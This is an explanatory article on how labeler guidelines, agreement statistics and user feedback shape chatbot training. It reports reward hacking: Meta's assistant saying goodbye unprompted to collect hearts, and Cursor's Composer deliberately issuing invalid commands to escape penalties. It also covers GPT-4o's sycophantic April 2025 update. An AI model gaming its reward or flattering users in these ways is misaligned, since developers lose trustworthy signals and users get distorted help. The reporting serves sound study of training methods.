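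The stated purpose in the OpenAI document that Wired saw is evaluation, "so we can measure how well AI models perform on those tasks". eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026) reported it that way. But Outlook Business quoted the sentence about measurement under a headline about training, and Storyboard18 wrote that OpenAI wanted the files to train models.

The evidence better supports evaluation than training as the purpose of the request. The request closely resembles GDPval, whose tasks also pair a request with a piece of real professional work. Developers have good reason to keep test tasks out of training, because a model trained on them will get a misleadingly high score. But OpenAI's wording does not rule out training. In its GDPval recruitment form, *Contribute to real-world knowledge work*, OpenAI tells applicants that it may share their details with partners who help with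 its "AI training projects". The sentence that Wired quoted also contains no promise to keep the files out of training.

Whatever the purpose, the contractor may have no right to share the file. For example, a former letting agent might upload a spreadsheet of overdue repairs that she made at work. Under US and British law, an employer normally owns the copyright in work that employees create as part of their jobs. Her old contract may also require her to keep the company's information confidential after she leaves. Deleting the landlord's name and address would give him some protection, but she might still need the company's permission to share the spreadsheet.

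The lawyers Wired consulted worried that OpenAI was relying on each contractor to judge what was confidential. They also warned that scrubbing can miss details that only context reveals, especially in code. Mercor's invented companies avoid part of the problem because no former employer owns the documents, but a consultant inventing a client may still borrow from a real one.

### How much do people still write?

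Models now write a large share of the responses that other models learn from. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which a model generated several answers and the team kept the correct ones. The other 200,000 or so came partly from the fine-tuning data for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. A still earlier model had generated the non-reasoning answers in that data, and human annotators checked them instead of writing them.

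Models have also begun to write grading criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models each propose criteria for a task, and a later step merges these criteria into one checklist.

None of this gives a figure for the industry, and the official summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic leave out the proportions. Developers' spending on vendors suggests that they still find human work worth buying, particularly hard prompts, reference answers and judgements about what good work looks like. Foody argues that AI labs need rubrics more than raw text, though his company sells rubrics.

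Even data that developers buy as human work may be partly synthetic. Vendors forbid labelers to use AI, but one retail expert told Dzieza that she broke the rule after Mercor cut her target time from eight hours a task to three and a half. She asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help her write a prompt they could not answer, then had another chatbot make it sound more human.

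## What are labelers told to do, and how consistently do they do it?

Developers and data vendors give labelers written guidelines that define a good response. Most guidelines are private, but OpenAI published part of its instructions for InstructGPT, with enough detail to show how a labeler would reach a decision.

### InstructGPT's instructions, step by step

In the excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues reproduce, a labeler reads a user's request and several model outputs, then judges whether each output is helpful, truthful and harmless.

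A *helpful* output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. OpenAI asked for clear language, no rambling, and an answer to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly. The output also shouldn't assume things the user never mentioned. If someone asks for a polite reply to an email, the output shouldn't claim that they are free next weekend. The draft email that offered Daniel Marsh two times for a visit failed this standard, unless the tenant had supplied those times.

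A *truthful* output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. For example, a summary must not add details that aren't in the original text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should correct the false premise rather than say the reason is unclear.

A *harmless* output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions. OpenAI's examples of harm include abusive language, sexual or violent content that the user didn't ask for, and bad real-world advice.

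These aims can conflict. For most tasks, OpenAI told labelers to rank a more truthful and harmless output above a more helpful one. They were to rank the more helpful output higher only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was outside "high stakes" domains such as loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice.

Suppose the tenant asks for an email to Marsh about the boiler and adds, "Can I stop paying rent until he fixes it?" A confident reply contains a polished email and an unqualified yes. A cautious reply contains a bare two-line email, a warning that withholding rent could put her tenancy at risk, and a suggestion to get local advice first.

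The labeler should rank the cautious reply first. The confident reply is more helpful in the narrow sense, since its email is better and its answer is direct. But that answer is wrong in many places, and the tenant could lose her home by acting on it. The exception doesn't apply, because the error is not slight and the question calls for legal advice.

If the tenant had asked how to bleed a radiator, the result could be different. A full, clear explanation that misnamed one valve would be much more helpful than a vague one and only slightly less truthful. The task isn't high-stakes, so the labeler should prefer the full explanation.

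When two outputs are about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, labelers ask which is more likely to harm the end user. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that they choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task. Labelers still have to decide what counts as "much" or "slightly", and someone who has never rented a home may judge the tenant's case differently from someone who has faced eviction.

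### A different priority for the training data

OpenAI wrote that excerpt for its final evaluations of the models. While labelers were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness. A labeler following those instructions could reasonably have ranked the confident reply first. The reward model would then have learned to score highly the kind of answer that the evaluation marked down.

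Ouyang and colleagues explain that prioritizing harmlessness in training would have required deciding when the model should refuse a request. The right decision depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

Anyone who quotes the published excerpt as InstructGPT's training standard therefore has the priorities in the wrong order. The model's behaviour is consistent with the order used in training. Ouyang and colleagues report that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and that it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 of the same size when they told it to be as biased as possible. The change of standard matters less for InstructGPT's win over GPT-3, because OpenAI trained neither model to put truthfulness first.

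Another of OpenAI's instructions, to reward humility about what the model knows, may have had a side effect. When researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to favor it.

### Looser and stricter guidelines

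In 2022, Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom: Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller one with more checking. But they told workers that "lying isn't helpful", and gave worked examples in more detailed instructions. In one, a model quoted a price of $317 for a flight, which they called "a terrible response" because the model had no access to fares. They also advised workers to be very suspicious of web links, since the model often made them up, but workers still often preferred replies containing links that didn't work.

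DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took a stricter approach with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided good behaviour into 23 short rules. In one task, a participant received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and judged whether Sparrow had. One rule bans specific legal advice but allows general answers about the law. A participant could use it to reject the confident reply to the tenant without weighing honesty against helpfulness. In a separate task, participants chose the best of several replies.

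Rules can only cover the problems their writers think of. When participants tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed a harm that no specific rule covered. Rules about single conversations also miss patterns across many conversations. Glaese and colleagues point out that a chatbot could avoid every stereotype and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists.

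OpenAI's later guidance is the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended the document to guide researchers and "AI trainers" who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* added that OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in that form, though parts of it came from existing documentation.

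By 2026 the Spec had grown into a ranked system of instructions, with fixed rules at the top and defaults that users can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its short examples, which show a compliant reply beside a violation. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant reply starts on the plan, while the violation opens with ethical questions. A labeler using InstructGPT's definition of "harmless" might have preferred the reply that opens with ethical questions.

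The Spec is a weaker guide to what labelers now see. OpenAI says it trains its models towards the Spec, but describes it as a statement of desired behaviour and not a full account of its training. OpenAI lists the Spec's readers as employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. Still, Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* ranked this kind of document very high among the things outsiders could realistically ask developers to disclose.

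Much of what outsiders know about vendors' guidelines comes from leaks. Futurism reports that in 2025 the magazine Inc. found "safety guidelines" from Surge AI that covered medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexual content. Surge replied that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, but it was last updated in July 2024. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly also from Surge, of websites that workers should use or avoid when helping to improve Claude's answers. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out.

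Business Insider also found confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI projects in public Google Docs belonging to Scale AI. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) notes that some of the files were editable. If those included labeling instructions, a stranger could have changed what labelers were told to do.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is how often two labelers make the same choice. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. The held-out labelers, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time, so screening did not give OpenAI an unusually consistent team. Still, the training labelers' rate is not obviously poor, because researchers on an earlier summarization project agreed with each other about as often.

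Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If labelers choose between two replies and pick each one half the time, two people guessing will agree in half of the cases. An agreement rate of 73 percent then gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46$$

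so the labelers are a little under halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. This only approximates InstructGPT's case, since its labelers ranked several outputs and could declare ties.

The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two labelers each flag 10 percent of prompts as sensitive. If they flagged at random, they would still agree 82 percent of the time, mostly on prompts that neither flagged. An agreement rate of 90 percent would therefore give a kappa of only 0.44.

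Krippendorff's alpha, which also works for larger groups, starts from disagreement. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

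| Judgement | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 0.45 (kappa, estimated) |
| InstructGPT, held-out labelers | 77.3% | 0.55 (kappa, estimated) |
| Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% | 0.26 (kappa, estimated) |
| Sparrow, best of three replies | 67% | 0.44 (alpha) |
| Sparrow, "was any specific rule broken?" | – | 0.53 (alpha) |
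| Sparrow, "was the general harm rule broken?" | – | 0.37 (alpha) |

The estimates assume a balanced choice between two replies. Sparrow's 67 percent agreement is better than a direct comparison with the InstructGPT figures suggests, because people choosing at random among three replies would agree only a third of the time.

The last two rows are the best evidence here that guidelines affect consistency, because people judged the same conversations both ways. Asking about specific rules produced more agreement than asking about harm in general, and more useful training data. Glaese and colleagues used the same labels to train two classifiers, one that checked conversations rule by rule and one that detected any violation. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the rule-by-rule classifier ranked them correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the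 other. Subtle rules remained difficult, and participants agreed little about what counted as a microaggression.

### Careless error or real disagreement?

An agreement rate of 73 percent has at least two possible explanations. In one, every pair contains a better reply and each labeler finds it 84 percent of the time. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of

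$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

In the other explanation, nobody makes mistakes. Labelers all agree on 46 percent of the pairs and split evenly over the remaining 54 percent as a matter of taste. Two of them then agree at a rate of

$$0.46 + \frac{0.54}{2} = 0.73$$

Hiring more labelers would help a lot in the first case, where a majority vote of three would find the better reply 93 percent of the time. In the second case, the vote would only show which taste most of those three people happened to share. OpenAI usually paid for one judgement of each pair, but telling the two cases apart takes several.

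In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several judgements per pair of replies. MultiPref has four for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Labelers disagreed about which reply was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers excluded cases where everyone's preference was slight or tied.

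The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

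Most of these causes of disagreement are not mistakes by labelers. For example, one person asking whether to buy a gold or silver necklace may want a 50-word answer, and another may want 350 words. Even the last row includes cases where two labelers saw the same error but disagreed about how much it mattered. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately about them, with a kappa just under 0.6. The percentages are therefore rough, but they still suggest that most disagreement is not due to carelessness.

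All 19 of the InstructGPT labelers who answered a satisfaction survey agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do.

A reward model can hide this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's majority ratings, which use a five-point scale. The model put the higher-scoring reply 1.57 points above the other where labelers agreed, and 1.22 points above it where they disagreed. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to favor one reply almost as strongly when labelers disagreed as when they agreed. The researchers found that a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply was better at identifying the pairs that divided labelers.

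Task design can also change the labels. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, describes an experiment with five versions of a labeling task. Depending on the version, people labeled 52 to 59 percent of the material as offensive and 27 to 34 percent as hate speech. The order of items also matters, because a mediocre reply may look worse right after an excellent one and labelers get tired.

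Showing labelers a suggested answer saves time but can make them less critical. In an example from Eckman and colleagues, a table lists a company's emissions as 533, but an AI suggests 523. Labelers may accept the AI's figure even though they only have to compare two numbers to catch the error. These experiments did not test comparisons of chatbot replies, where the effects could be larger or smaller. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data.

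### Catching careless work

Sparrow's participants began with five to ten practice tasks, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation. Glaese and colleagues also created test examples whose right answer should have been clear to anyone who understood the task. They used ratings only from people who passed at least 75 percent of these.

On a test of four two-choice questions, someone guessing at random would score at least 75 percent almost a third of the time. With 20 such questions, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

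Similar checks are still in use. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used Prolific to recruit 424 fact-checkers with approval rates of at least 80 percent on earlier work. The study used attention checks, disabled copying and pasting, and had submissions reviewed by hand. Blocking paste makes it harder to submit a chatbot's text, but people can still follow a chatbot's opinion.

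Eckman and colleagues recommend testing labelers on a "gold set" of items with known answers before real work starts, then monitoring agreement as the work proceeds. They contrast this with the common practice of sending out a PDF of instructions and checking quality after the data is in. Early checks let a developer fix a confusing instruction before it affects thousands of labels.

Some developers add reviewers, as OpenAI did for the professional tasks in GDPval. Anthropic used a lighter check in 2022. Bai and colleagues identified the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80 percent of the data and assessed the quality and variety of their conversations, but not their choices between replies. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. The crowdworkers' low agreement with Anthropic's own researchers gives some reason to doubt this, though the researchers' taste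 was not necessarily better.

A gold set works well for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a reply invented a fact. For more subjective questions, such as whether an email is too blunt, it can favour labelers who share the researchers' taste, as OpenAI's screening test might have done. Filtering the data afterwards can have the same effect. HelpSteer2's original public release left out examples with high disagreement among labelers, so Zhang and colleagues had to restore them to study them.

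### Whose judgement does the model learn?

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT labelers a voluntary survey about their backgrounds, and 19 of about 40 replied. Of those who replied, 22 percent (about four people) were Filipino, 22 percent were Bangladeshi and 17 percent were American. The half who didn't reply could have had quite different backgrounds.

The labelers for the three projects had different backgrounds, but most had degrees:

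| | InstructGPT (19 people) | Anthropic's select workers (28 people) | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | US | UK |
| White | 32% | 68% | 81% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 48% |
| Have a degree | 89% | 71% | 100% |

These figures count people, not labels. When a few prolific workers produce most of a dataset, as they did at Anthropic, a survey of the whole team is a poor guide to whose choices the model learned.

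Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the wishes of the customers who supplied prompts, as well as the preferences of the labelers and researchers. A customer may want something that its users don't, such as a chatbot that keeps them on a platform for as long as possible. Ouyang and colleagues also say nobody can train a system to match everyone's preferences at once.

The InstructGPT paper offers some evidence that the model did not simply learn the quirks of particular labelers. The researchers split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labelers they had trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the fifth group 69.6 percent of the time. This result and the held-out labelers' preference for InstructGPT both suggest that what the model learned carries over to similar people, but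 neither test shows whether a wider public would agree.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader group of 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the replies on a sliding scale. The researchers gave them no guidelines about what made a reply good. They also included samples of 300 people each from the UK and the US, roughly matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity.

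The ranking of the models changed with who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among Americans, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third rose seven places in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. As the group shrank from 100 people to 10, it became more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that the whole US sample rated well on average, but these choices left non-white participants worse off than a representative group's choices did. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. Survey researchers routinely reweight unrepresentative samples,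 but according to Eckman and colleagues, machine-learning researchers typically don't.

Even the most popular model in the US sample was participants' first choice at most 45 percent of the time when it was one of four options, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

PRISM probably overstates how much people disagree about everyday requests, because the researchers encouraged many participants to discuss their values or controversial subjects. Views on abortion probably vary more than views on an email about a boiler. But PRISM may miss other disagreements, because all the participants spoke English and the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

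Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers could train models to adapt to the preferences of different groups. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM's ratings and personal profiles to study fine-tuning a model for each individual.

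## How do users' chats and ratings become training data, and do they improve models?

A labeler who judges an email to Daniel Marsh has to guess what the tenant wanted, while the tenant knows and may show it by pressing a thumbs-down button, asking for a softer version, or copying the email and leaving. Developers can collect such reactions from far more people than any vendor could hire. But users aren't trained to rate replies, and most never rate any.

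### From user log to training example

A developer first works out which chats it may use. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on chats from individual accounts, but not on Temporary Chats, on new conversations after the user opts out or, by default, on business customers' data. If someone who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may train on a chat if the user allows it, gives feedback on it or has opted in separately, such as through its tester programme, or if the chat is flagged for safety. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

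Anthropic says it then separates the chat from the user's ID, such as an email address, and filters or obscures sensitive data. Separating the ID leaves Marsh's name in the tenant's message, so his privacy depends on the filter. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal identifiers from its training sets wherever possible.

People may also read the chat. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes a notice in Google's chatbot: "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI." OpenAI's help page doesn't mention reviewers, but the company may still have them.

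Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains how it samples from eligible chats or removes duplicates. Both companies probably do both, since OpenAI did so for InstructGPT and users of any popular chatbot will send many near-identical prompts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers. All six appeared to train on chats by default, but their policies often lacked essential information about how they did it.

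The tenant's chat can then provide a prompt for a newer model to answer, a demonstration (the logged reply) or a preference signal (her reaction to that reply).

Using logged replies as demonstrations is risky. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been instruction-tuned. Its score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares replies to general requests, and from 81.9 to 73.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Some of the logged replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

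### What a reaction can mean

Every signal has an obvious interpretation and at least one awkward alternative.

| Signal | Obvious interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The reply was good or bad | It agreed with the user, or rightly refused a request |
| Choice between two replies | The chosen reply is better | It is friendlier, and the user can't check the facts |
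| Regenerated reply | The first reply failed | The user wanted to see another version |
| Edited reply | The edit corrects a fault | The user has different taste or new information |
| Follow-up correction | The reply missed the point | The user changed their mind or left something out |
| Accepted code | The code was useful | The programmer plans to fix or delete it later |

Users retry a request much more often than they praise a response. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a dataset of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, in 26.5 percent of messages. They repeated the request without comment in 4.8 percent and expressed praise or satisfaction in 1.25 percent.

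Many corrections apply only to the person who makes them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. They used a model to classify each piece of negative feedback, and it classified only 48 percent as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

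Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset from Chatbot Arena, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's safety training. A developer that rewarded every praised reply would train its model to comply with such requests.

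Chatbot developers can't easily see how users edit responses. If a user pastes a drafted email into her mail program and fixes it there, the developer never sees the correction. Edits are easier to observe in coding tools because programmers work inside them, but the resulting labels can still be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source setup that counts a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if the programmer makes other edits or waits more than 10 seconds. The setup therefore records a rejection even if the programmer is still checking the code after 10 seconds.

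### When unhappy users rate more often

Suppose 10,000 people each get one reply, and 7,500 of them are happy with it. Only 2 percent leave a rating, and unhappy users are three times as likely to do so as happy ones. That means 1.33 percent of happy users and 4 percent of unhappy users leave a rating:

$$7{,}500 \times 0.0133 \approx 100 \text{ thumbs up}, \qquad 2{,}500 \times 0.04 = 100 \text{ thumbs down}$$

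The developer sees 50 percent approval when the true figure is 75 percent. In general, if a share $s$ of users is happy and unhappy users are $k$ times as likely to rate, then the share of ratings that are positive is

$$\frac{s}{s + k(1-s)}$$

The 2 percent does not appear in this formula. It affects how many ratings the developer gets, and so how much the approval rate varies by chance, but a million users would still produce 50 percent approval.

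If $k$ stayed at 3 for every model, the developer could still use the ratings to tell which model was better. A model that satisfied 80 percent of users would get 57 percent approval and beat a model with 50 percent approval. But a model's manner can change who rates it. A very warm chatbot might satisfy only 70 percent of users but make the happy ones as likely to rate as the unhappy ones. Its $k$ would then be 1 and its approval 70 percent, 13 points higher than the model that satisfied 80 percent. A developer could check for this by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, including people who would never have left a rating.

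### Learning from what users type next

Written complaints contain more information than a thumbs-down, since they can explain what went wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether this helps in training. They took requests whose replies had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new replies, either from the request alone or with the complaint as well. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, using 20,000 conversations in each setting. The results for WildChat were as follows, with higher scores better on both tests:

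| Replies used for fine-tuning | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess unspoken wishes makes it worse at following clear instructions. In the pasta example, the model would learn to answer a request for a pasta recipe with a vegan one.

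Part of the noise came from the researchers' method. They also used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints, and when they checked it against conversations they had labeled by hand, it found only 36 percent of the feedback. About four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated feedback because the judges couldn't recognize a good correction. They had a larger and a smaller model revise 1,000 replies from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of revisions that resolved the user's complaint from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model, and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one. A judge model was then shown only the request and the two revisions. When only the revision written with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge preferred it in 34 percent of the larger model's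 cases and 54 percent of the smaller model's.

This is a fair criticism of comparisons in which the judge never sees the complaint. But the main result is partly built into the test, because a model that has read a complaint is more likely to address it. The automatic check of whether a revision had worked also agreed poorly with human annotation on the real conversations (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher on replies where the researchers had planted errors (kappa 0.81), and feedback helped there too. The researchers didn't train a model on the revisions, so they showed that feedback can repair the current reply, but not that it improves replies to later users.

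Jin and colleagues used WildChat conversations from 1,268 users to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to prefer each revised reply to the original. Training on unfiltered revisions raised the model's score on held-out requests from WildChat users by 2.5 points. The gain was 23.4 points when an existing reward model first removed the poor revisions, so the method still relied on preference data from elsewhere. Conversations from all 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount of data from ten.

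To measure what the feedback added, the researchers trained another copy on replies that the model had rewritten without seeing the feedback. A judge model compared both copies' replies to the held-out requests with ChatGPT's original replies. The copy trained with feedback beat ChatGPT 52.0 percent of the time, and the other copy did so 46.3 percent of the time. On AlpacaEval, the two copies differed by only half a point. The paper's most striking result was a rise on AlpacaEval from 20.9 to 77.9 percent, using a different method that scored replies against a summary of each user's past chats. The same training without those summaries reached 77.0 percent, so knowing about the users explains very little of the rise.

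Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid rewriting replies. Their method measures how the model's view of its own reply changes once it has read the user's next message. For each token $y_i$ of the reply, they compute

$$A_i = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far and $o$ is the follow-up. Suppose the tenant answers a draft with "No threats, please". If the model gave the word "withhold" a probability of 0.20 before reading this and 0.02 afterwards, then $A_i$ is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar emails. If she had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and the model would learn almost nothing.

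The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. AlpacaEval scores rose by 0.9 to 8.2 points. The model with the largest gain, Qwen3-4B, also lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding prompts. When trained on a random sample of WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6 and got slightly worse at the hard prompts. The gains were modest but required no labelers or separate reward model.

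### Live tests at Meta and Cursor

Users of Meta's chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and about 0.1 percent of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts from a million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. At the usual rate, collecting that many takes about 100 million replies. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, including those that users liked but didn't react to.

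Meta then trained three versions of its assistant, varying how much weight predicted hearts had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgements. It tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
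| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. Han and colleagues present this result as a gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent fall in the helpfulness score.

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The model trained most heavily on hearts began to end conversations unprompted. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

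Coding tools can reward something closer to the result the user wants. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the coding company Cursor describes training its autocomplete model on suggestions that programmers accepted or rejected. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

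$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless $p$ is above 25 percent. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 percent higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, which means that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The benefit was that they had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a newly trained version every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.3 percent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error, so it is hard to know how reliable these small changes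 are.

Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught both problems and changed the reward. A sudden fall in the number of edits is much easier to notice than a chatbot becoming too agreeable.

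### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had that difficulty with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

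OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to user ratings. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy under control. OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. Its shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

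OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings mattered. They plausibly contributed, and Meta's experiment makes that more plausible.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Before launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, choices between replies and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Because the model had learned to win approval, it was likely to do well in a test of user approval. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the user metrics looked good.

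### Do users ask for things that labelers wouldn't?

The same episode is also evidence that user data is valuable. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. A labeler inventing prompts in 2024 could easily have missed that change.

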